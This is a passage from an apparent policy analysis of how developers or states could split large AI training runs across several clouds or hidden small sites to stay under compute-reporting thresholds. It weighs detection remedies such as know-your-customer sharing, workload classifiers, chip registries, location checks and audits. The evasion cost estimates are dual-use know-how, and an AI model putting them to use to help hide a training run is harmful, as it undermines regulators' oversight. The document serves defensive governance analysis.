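| Compute needed at a single site | Clouds if splitting wastes nothing | Clouds by Epoch AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 3 | 4 |
| 10²⁶ | 5 | 8 |
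| 2 × 10²⁶ | 10 | 18 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 25 | 55 |

The higher numbers are probably too low, since experiments with small models lost far more than the rule predicts when they used more than eight replicas. The rule may be too pessimistic for eight large replicas. Charles and colleagues measured a 25% loss at 2.4 billion parameters, and at that loss seven clouds would be enough. Reinforcement learning would also reduce the number of clouds needed, because most of that work can be split with almost no loss. If reinforcement learning takes half the compute, six clouds are enough.

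Heim and colleagues think a well-chosen threshold could make it impractical to split a run across cloud providers. Each new generation of models takes roughly ten times as much compute as the last. If regulators set the threshold just above the compute used for current models, a developer would need more than ten providers to train the next generation unnoticed, or about 18 by Epoch AI's rule. It would be hard to find that many with enough chips.

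This protects against runs at the frontier but not against smaller ones. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a fifth the size of Grok 4's, and eight clouds could handle it. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that it falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year, which two clouds could supply. In two years it would take 1.1 × 10²⁵, so a developer that waited could train it at one cloud without triggering a report.

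### Why a few large pieces are technically easy

Each of the eight pieces needs about 5,500 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of their top speed. The five-cloud example assumed 50%, which is less cautious. Clusters of this size avoid most of the difficulties of distributed training.

By the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP should train a model with about 900 billion parameters. Training a model that size takes 9 terabytes of memory, and 5,500 H100s have 440 terabytes. Each cloud could therefore hold a full replica, so the developer wouldn't have to shrink the model or divide it between sites. The clouds could exchange updates over ordinary business lines.

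A developer could also avoid replicas by training at one cloud after another, moving the partly trained model to the next cloud whenever the current one nears the cap. Seferis and Fist consider this the most straightforward kind of structuring because the training itself hardly changes. This approach loses almost no efficiency, so five clouds would be enough, but it needs either much larger clusters or much more time.

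The table compares the options at a rent of $2.74 per H100 per hour, the price of completed rentals in mid-October 2026 according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| | Single site | Eight clouds at once | Five clouds in turn, fast | Five clouds in turn, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s at each site | 29,200 | 5,500 | 29,200 | 5,800 |
| Time at each site | 100 days | 100 days | 20 days | 100 days |
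| Length of the run | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days | 500 days |
| Total FLOP | 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Total rent | $192 million | $288 million | $192 million | $192 million |

The fast version needs five clouds that can each host the whole run, and Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten can do this for a frontier model. The slow version takes nearly 18 months, the longest they think a developer would accept. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a competitor that starts when the slow run ends could train an equally good model with less than a quarter of the compute.

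BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeats a calculation from the think tank RAND that a developer could in theory have divided this run into 58 pieces of 10²² FLOP. The calculation leaves out any efficiency loss, so it applies only if the pieces run one after another. By Epoch AI's rule, a parallel run would have needed about 156 pieces.

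### Large orders in a tight market

Even one of the eight pieces is a large order of 13 million chip-hours. It would cost $36 million at the October price for completed rentals, or $46 million at the median advertised price of $3.53 per chip-hour.

The developer would also be looking for chips during a shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes buyers rushing to get chips from both the largest clouds and smaller ones that specialize in AI. By early September 2026, H100 rents had risen 22% in a month, to $3.28 an hour, according to a Korean-language news report by 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Companies that couldn't get enough newer chips were reportedly turning to older ones.

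A developer would need eight providers that each had 5,500 H100s free for the same 100 days. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a rating of companies that rent out AI chips, counts 323 providers. Nanos, Harshe and Kruse reviewed 77 of them and gave only 19 one of their top four grades. They also write that the supply of chips "has gone to zero".

Seferis and Fist assume fewer than ten suitable clouds because few can host a frontier run. But each cloud in a parallel run has to host only one piece, and more companies can supply 5,500 chips than 29,200. One piece needs about 30 Nvidia GB200 racks and 6 megawatts of power, based on Epoch AI's figures for those racks.

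Each piece, at 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, also has nearly six times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 and almost as much as GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Seferis and Fist likewise say that if a frontier model were split, every piece would use a significant fraction of frontier training compute.

A cloud's sales staff would notice a new customer placing such an order, but under the cap in this example they would have nothing to report. Renting from several clouds is also normal, so a regulator couldn't treat it as a sign of evasion. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

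### Hardware that no cloud provider sees

A per-provider cap may not cover companies that use their own compute. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Meta also train frontier models. If a cap applied only to compute sold to outside customers, they could train a model of any size in one building without triggering it, and would gain nothing by splitting the run.

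Even if a cap included in-house compute, it would be weaker there. Heim and colleagues point out that no independent party checks the numbers when the developer is also the provider, and they compare this with corporations that run their own banks.

Splitting a run becomes useful when a rule applies to clusters regardless of who owns them, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Rahman built a simulator to estimate whether a rich developer could break the treaty by training at many unregistered sites, each below the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. In the simulations, such a developer could reach every threshold in current law and the treaty's limit on training runs.

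| Target | Cost of hardware | Single-site compute for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (draft treaty) | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act) | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (SB 53) | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The cost rises much faster than the compute. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP multiplies it by 19, and going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ by more than 120. The model's quality also lags behind the compute used, because averaging many replicas wastes compute and small sites can't hold a model of the best size. For $3.8 billion, the developer would get a model equivalent to one trained with about as much compute as GPT-4. The eight-cloud run would produce a model equivalent to one trained with nearly five times that compute, for less than $300 million in rent.

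Rahman counts only the compute left after the losses from distributing the run, but California's threshold applies to every FLOP performed. The most expensive run would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, so a developer would cross that threshold before spending the full $3.8 billion. These estimates also assume that the treaty limits only the speed of an unregistered cluster. The treaty's newer limit on memory would raise the cost of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP by about half.

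Neither the EU nor California requires anyone to register clusters. A developer willing to break their laws today could train at one large site without reporting it, which would be far cheaper than using thousands of small ones. Rahman's figures for those two laws therefore describe a future in which the same thresholds apply alongside a cluster registry.

They also assume that the developer can train for two years. Rahman gets this limit from an Epoch AI formula for the longest run worth doing:

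T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here T is in years, and the three rates are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for hardware, software and spending on AI. When these grow quickly, a developer does better to start later with better chips, better methods and more money. Each year, computing per dollar currently grows by a factor of 1.37, algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, and spending on the largest runs by a factor of 3.5, so the longest sensible run is about four and a half months.

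Rahman expects the treaty to slow these rates to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which extends the limit to 740 days. Without that slowdown, a developer would need more than five times as many chips to do the same amount of computing in four and a half months, plus more to make up for the extra losses. Rahman says even six-month runs could pass the thresholds, though they would produce worse models.

The estimates are much more reliable for smaller runs. Covenant-72B was already trained over the public internet with about half of 10²⁴ FLOP, using roughly 18 H100-equivalents per participant, close to the treaty's limit of 16. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, Rahman has to extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas to runs with up to 300 times as many parameters and up to 250 times as many replicas. Rahman also assumes, in the developer's favor, that it always has enough fresh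 text to train on and that every site finishes its work on time. But better training methods could make such runs cheaper than Rahman estimates.

A developer that could do the training might still be unable to keep it secret. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a post about Rahman's findings, calls it "highly unlikely" that such an operation could stay hidden once the treaty was in force. Rahman calls the costs "economically unpalatable" at present, but thinks developers might pay them if rules began to block their work.

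### How much the concentration of chips helps

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think people exaggerate the danger of decentralized training. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they count only around a dozen companies with enough data centers to train a frontier model, and argue that a government could monitor those companies and track their chip purchases. Companies that rent out chips already know which customers use large amounts. Anyone else who tried to build enough capacity in secret would need a great deal of money, suitable sites and scarce chips.

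The ownership figures support this argument for frontier runs, but it is weaker for a fixed threshold, which falls further behind the frontier every year. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025. If the five largest owners had 71% of them, everyone else had more than 4 million, about 100 times as many as the eight-cloud run needs. Some of those chips are in China or already in use, but more than a dozen companies could now do a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

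The Transformer article also says that anyone linking small data centers would need huge amounts of fiber, and that a government could easily spot the construction. This is true of ordinary synchronization at frontier scale. DiLoCo was designed to avoid the need for so much fiber, and a developer with eight large sites could use existing lines.

Large chip purchases are easier to trace than small ones. Rahman agrees with Heim and Pilz that private companies in market economies couldn't spend billions of dollars on AI chips without attracting attention. But $1.6 million buys only a few dozen chips, and public data would not be enough to follow orders that small. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes "a significant minority" of the world's AI compute to customers other than the large companies it tracks. Governments could learn more by demanding sales records from chipmakers and dealers.

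Heim and Pilz's objection is strong against a secret network built to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but weak against one built to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. It partly applies to the eight-cloud run, because each cloud would know about its own large customers, but only if the clouds share that information.

### Funded developers and volunteer networks

Epoch AI doubts that decentralized runs will reach the frontier this decade, which seems to conflict with Rahman's results. In the Transformer article, Epoch AI's Ege Erdil says that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible, but that it might be possible across several small data centers.

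A volunteer network and a well-funded developer differ mainly in who supplies the chips. The network has to persuade thousands of owners to contribute, and those owners may have the wrong hardware or leave halfway through. The developer can buy suitable chips, install the same kind at every site and keep them running until training ends.

Epoch AI and Rahman also forecast different things. Epoch AI asks whether decentralized runs will catch up with the world's largest runs, which keep growing, while Rahman asks whether a run could pass a fixed threshold.

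Rahman concludes at one point that distributed runs could produce models "as capable as current frontier models". The simulator's results don't support this. Its distributed run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model equivalent to one trained at a single site with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 24 times that single-site figure.

### Who would have a reason to split a run

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts those who might try to defeat compute controls into companies, well-funded groups outside government, and governments. Their reasons for splitting a run and their access to chips would differ considerably.

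The leading AI companies have the money and the chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, by Epoch AI's median estimates. But they have little reason to hide a run from a law that only requires reports, since splitting it adds $96 million in rent in the eight-cloud example. A law that could delay or forbid the run would give them a much stronger motive.

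A company as large as OpenAI would also find it hard to stay below a cap on each customer's total use. A cloud needs about 5,800 H100s to reach a cap of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, and OpenAI uses roughly 300 times as many. Even if it divided its work equally among 50 clouds, each would supply about six times the cap. Much of that compute goes to experiments and to answering users' questions, so the reports would contain little information about any particular training run. If the cap applied to each run instead, the clouds would have to work out which of OpenAI's chips were training the same model.

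A smaller company is a more likely candidate for the eight-cloud run. Nanos and colleagues write for startups with computing budgets of up to billions of dollars, so some could afford the rent. Such a company may not rent much else, so it could more easily stay under a cap on its total use at each cloud. It would still have to find the chips, though, and it would probably want to sell the finished model. Customers and regulators could then see how capable the model was and ask how much compute it took. A strong result would suggest a large run but not prove it, because better algorithms might also explain it.

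Groups outside government, such as criminals, may be able to afford a 10²⁴ FLOP training run, but they would need an unusual reason to do one in secret. The resulting model would be much weaker than the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anyone can already download that model and adapt it for a small fraction of the cost of training one from scratch.

Governments would have the strongest motive to split a run if a treaty banned large training runs and they feared that a rival was breaking it. They could afford Rahman's $3.8 billion, buy chips through many agencies and companies, and order staff to keep quiet. Rahman expects chip registries and rewards for whistleblowers to work less well against governments than against private groups. Even so, a government using only small sites would get a model far behind today's frontier, unless better training methods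 reduced the losses.

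## How regulators could count or detect a split run

A regulator could learn the total compute of the eight-cloud run by requiring the developer to report it or by combining the cloud providers' records. A company or government that secretly uses its own chips may leave no such records, so inspectors would have to find the hardware or someone who knows about it.

### Adding up compute by developer

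A law with a per-provider cap could also require each developer to report its total compute across all sites and suppliers. The EU and California already count compute this way. For each run, the developer would list its suppliers and the chip-hours it used at each one, and the regulator would check the list against the cloud providers' records.

The rule would have to treat companies under common control as one developer, or a group could rent from each cloud through a different subsidiary. It would also need to specify who reports when one cloud rents chips from another and resells them, because otherwise the same chip-hours might be counted twice or not at all.

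The burden on other developers is small, since large developers already estimate their training compute for the EU. But a dishonest developer can leave a supplier off the list. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates cloud billing records as a check that governments could use now, but notes that these records don't cover chips a developer owns.

Lawmakers could also ban splitting a run to avoid the cap, as US banking law bans splitting deposits to avoid transaction reports. Such rules need enforcement. According to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, regulators did not enforce the bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was low. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, banks reported far more transactions, and customers tried harder to avoid the reports.

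### Proving that the pieces belong to one run

If a cap applies to each run instead of each customer, the regulator also has to show that workloads at different clouds trained the same model. Matching dates and similar numbers of chips would suggest this, but a large developer may train several models at once.

Saved copies of the weights would be better evidence. In plain DiLoCo, every replica loads the same weights after each outer step, so copies saved at two clouds at that moment would be identical. Inspectors could compare short fingerprints of the files without seeing the weights. Two separate projects could match once because they started from the same public model, but repeated matches throughout training would be hard to explain innocently. In gossip methods the replicas differ slightly, so inspectors would have to compare the weights themselves.

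Cloud providers normally don't see a customer's weights, so the regulator would need the developer's cooperation or the legal power to demand them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips log their training activity and that developers provide a training transcript, a record of how they trained the model. Without a matching transcript, an inspector who finds part of a model's weights can't tell whether they came from a large run or a small one.

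*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that would intercept data passing between chips and check it against the developer's declaration. Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but much of this technology is unbuilt or untested.

### Sharing customer records among clouds

Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme in 2023 in which each cloud provider would identify its largest customers. For a company, the provider would record its registration, address and directors, and anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it. The provider would also ask what the customer plans to do with the chips and track the customer's total compute, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold.

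In the eight-cloud example, each piece is about 94% of the cap, so all eight clouds would get the 80% warning. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, the developer would need 18 clouds to stay below the 50% level on each one.

A cloud provider learns from a warning only that it has a large customer. To find the customer's total computing use, providers have to compare records, which contain commercial secrets. Competitors that exchange such information may also break US antitrust law. Egan and Heim recommend that the government publish guidance on what providers may share, or that Congress protect the sharing by statute. They cite a cybersecurity precedent in which US antitrust agencies said that a well-designed system for sharing threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

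They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers on both their lists without revealing the others. In its basic form, the method doesn't add up how much compute each customer used, so someone would still have to do that. If every cloud provider sent its figures to a government office, the office could calculate the totals without showing any provider its competitors' records. The government would then hold a confidential list of who was training large models and on what scale.

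One weakness of the scheme is that a customer could use a different shell company at each cloud. Each cloud would have to check its own customers for this, and Egan and Heim suggest that a government team also investigate, since few customers need so much compute. A US scheme might also miss part of a run if the developer rented some of its chips abroad, and strict US rules could push customers toward countries with weaker ones.

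Banking has international institutions for this problem. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets common standards, and 166 national financial intelligence units share information through the Egmont Group. Egan and Heim want a similar body for compute. They would start with diplomacy, but note that the United States could ultimately withhold chips from countries or companies that refused to take part.

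The burden should be far smaller than in banking, where complying with financial crime rules cost US institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold around the compute used for GPT-4, which only a few models had reached at the time.

### Detecting structuring from workload records

Seferis and Fist argue that regulators could probably detect a split run with information that clouds already collect. Their method works like this:

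1. Each cloud labels its workloads. A workload counts as training if the customer says it is, or if its total compute, speed and bandwidth between machines all exceed set levels. If only some do, it counts as potentially training.
2. The clouds send the figures for large workloads to a central body, using a code for each customer instead of a name.
3. For every period of time, the central body adds up each customer's workloads that ran one after another.
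4. It also adds up workloads that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
5. If the compute or the average speed exceeds a limit, it marks the customer for inspection.

For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, they suggest labeling workloads from 10²⁴ FLOP upward, so that small pieces also appear in the records. They would set the speed limit low enough that training a frontier model below it would take more than three or four years. Spreading 10²⁶ FLOP over three and a half years takes about 2,300 H100s running at 40% of their top speed. Each piece of the eight-cloud run uses 5,500, so the central body would flag it for its speed without adding the pieces together.

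The drawback is that anyone training on 2,300 H100s could face an inspection, even for a short run. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because few companies work at this scale and missing a dangerous run could be much worse. They also argue that disguising a workload can only add activity, since the computation for training still has to happen somewhere.

Their case is weaker for small pieces that run in parallel. They expect the traffic between replicas to remain large and regular even if it falls a thousandfold. They acknowledge that the method would fail if replicas could train almost independently, but they think this is unlikely at the frontier, partly because the only low-communication experiments they knew of used small models.

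Since those experiments, the traffic has fallen much further. Covenant-72B's peers sent over 4,000 times less data than they would have by exchanging uncompressed updates at every step. Regulators would have to set the data limit in step 4 low enough to catch such exchanges, or drop the limit and add up the compute for everything a customer trains at the same time. The second option would also flag developers training several unrelated models, and inspectors would have to distinguish these from split runs.

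The method also depends on recognizing training. The classifier in Rahman and Tajdari (2026), *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, did this with 98.2% accuracy, using readings such as power draw and temperature that don't expose the customer's code or data. It was less accurate on the hardest disguised workloads, and the tests used at most eight chips at once, so they don't show how well it would work on a cluster of thousands.

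Kryś and colleagues are less optimistic than Seferis and Fist. They think detecting the parallel pieces of a split run will be difficult unless cloud providers share information, and say that work on customer identification and workload monitoring is moving too slowly. Seferis and Fist call international cooperation the main challenge. Their method also covers only chips at participating cloud providers, so regulators couldn't use it to find a developer's own hidden cluster.

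### Counting a cluster's memory

A rule on clusters can cover hardware that no cloud provider rents out. The first version of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limited unregistered clusters only by speed, to the equivalent of 16 H100s. This limit didn't account for older chips that have a lot of memory relative to their speed and so can hold larger models.

In Rahman's example, 50 Nvidia A100s are together slightly slower than 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280. The extra memory raises the size of the largest model an unregistered site can train from roughly 91 billion parameters to 240 billion, which avoids much of the waste from training a model that is too small.

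Rahman therefore proposed registering any cluster, regardless of the cluster's speed, with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips. MIRI has added this limit to the draft treaty. It would raise the cost of an illicit 10²⁵ FLOP model from $31 million to roughly $46 million and force a developer to use about five times as many sites to produce an equally good model.

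The treaty already counts small clusters as one if they work together, but MIRI acknowledges that this is hard to enforce, because someone caught with one cluster could deny that it was part of anything larger. The memory limit applies to each site separately, so an inspector doesn't have to prove that a site was working with others.

The limit would not affect every split run. In Rahman's simulations, the cheapest setups for 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP already have no more than 1,280 gigabytes at each site, so they would cost the same. The limit would also do little to identify who is renting chips. In the eight-cloud run, every cluster is more than 300 times the limit and would be on the register, but under its owner's name rather than the customer's.

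Few others would have to register. Workstations with four to eight chips and standard AI servers with 640 gigabytes are well below the limit.

### Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry tracks individual chips instead of clusters. Owners report each purchase, transfer and disposal to a government or treaty body. According to Rahman, a registry is especially useful against split runs because they need more chips.

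New chips are easier to find than existing ones because so few factories make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Rahman's 10²⁵ FLOP run needs 544 chips, or about one in 6,000 of that last group.

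Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The data centers that Epoch AI has identified hold only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden hardware is the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls.

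A chip could help prove its own location. In a method that Brass and Aarne proposed in 2024, a server at a known place sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so

d ≤ ct / 2

where d is the distance between the server and the chip, c is the speed of light and t is the time until the reply arrives. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. Several servers in different places narrow down the area. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer, as long as its key stays secret.

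Timing a chip's replies to a server can show that the chip is still in the right country or region, but not which building it is in. Even placing a chip within 50 kilometers requires a nearby server and a reply within a third of a millisecond. Inspectors would still have to check chips' reported locations on site, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends. If many chips stopped responding at once, that would also be a warning sign.

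The main obstacle is the chips already in use. They have no tracking software, and Scher and colleagues note that owners could refuse an update. Rahman says many of these chips can't be upgraded, so they will stay untracked until they wear out or become obsolete. Because a run can mix different kinds of chips, a developer could also combine old, untracked chips with registered ones.

New chips may not be secure enough either. Researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' hardware. Baker and colleagues warn that fixing such flaws could mean replacing millions of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

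### Whistleblowers, audits and inspections

A secret run across many sites needs people to buy, install and repair the hardware, and any of them might report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal exports of AI chips. The Senate has passed it, according to Rahman, but the House does not appear to have voted on it as of early December 2026. Rahman recommends a parallel program for illegal training runs, which the bill doesn't cover.

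The chance of discovery grows quickly with the number of sites. If each of n sites independently has a chance p of exposure, the chance that at least one comes to light is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Rahman's cheapest setups use 2 sites for 10²⁴ FLOP, 34 for 10²⁵ and 4,706 for 10²⁶. If each site has a 1% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 2% for the smallest run, 29% for the middle one and almost 100% for the largest. MIRI argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites and could not keep all its technicians quiet. Rahman's simulations require far fewer sites, and a few trusted people could run the two needed for 10²⁴ FLOP.

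When a developer rents chips from several clouds, each cloud's staff maintain the hardware and know about only their piece of the run. The people who know the whole plan work for the developer, and adding more clouds doesn't greatly increase their number.

Purchase audits work better for rented chips. The bills from all eight clouds should appear in the developer's accounts and add up to $288 million, so a single audit could reveal a split run that the separate cloud reports would miss. Audits also work against a private company that buys its own chips on a large scale. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a hidden run the size of Llama 3.1's would cost $441 million, which would be hard to spend unnoticed.

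Inspectors can also visit suspected sites at short notice. Rahman cites a nuclear precedent, in which the United States and Russia agreed to allow up to 18 inspections a year. Evidence at one site might expose the others, but training runs that use newer methods can continue after losing a site, so Rahman recommends coordinated inspections of the suspected sites. Inspectors need some idea of where to look, which they could get from a chip registry or a tip.

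Rahman rates limits on internet bandwidth and monitoring of internet traffic as poor remedies.

### Comparing the remedies

Rahman rates how well the memory limit, the chip registry, whistleblower programs and inspections would work against states and other groups. The table uses those ratings for states and for companies with their own chips. The remaining entries are rough judgments based on the evidence above.

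| Remedy | Company renting from clouds | Company with its own chips | State | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports its total | High with audits | Medium with audits | Low | Low |
| Clouds share customer records | High if all clouds take part | None | Low | Low |
| Memory limit for clusters | Very low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Chip registry with location checks | Low | High | Medium | Low |
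| Whistleblower rewards | Medium | High | Low | Very low |
| Purchase audits | High | High for large runs | Low | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman's high rating for whistleblower rewards seems right for runs with hundreds of sites, but too high for the smallest ones.

Audits would do little against a state, which controls its own auditors. Whistleblowers there would need a safe way to report, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests guaranteeing them asylum. It rates whistleblower programs and interviews with AI staff as highly feasible within a year. Baker and colleagues add that national intelligence agencies could look for hidden sites without the other country's consent, though they might struggle to prove their findings to others.
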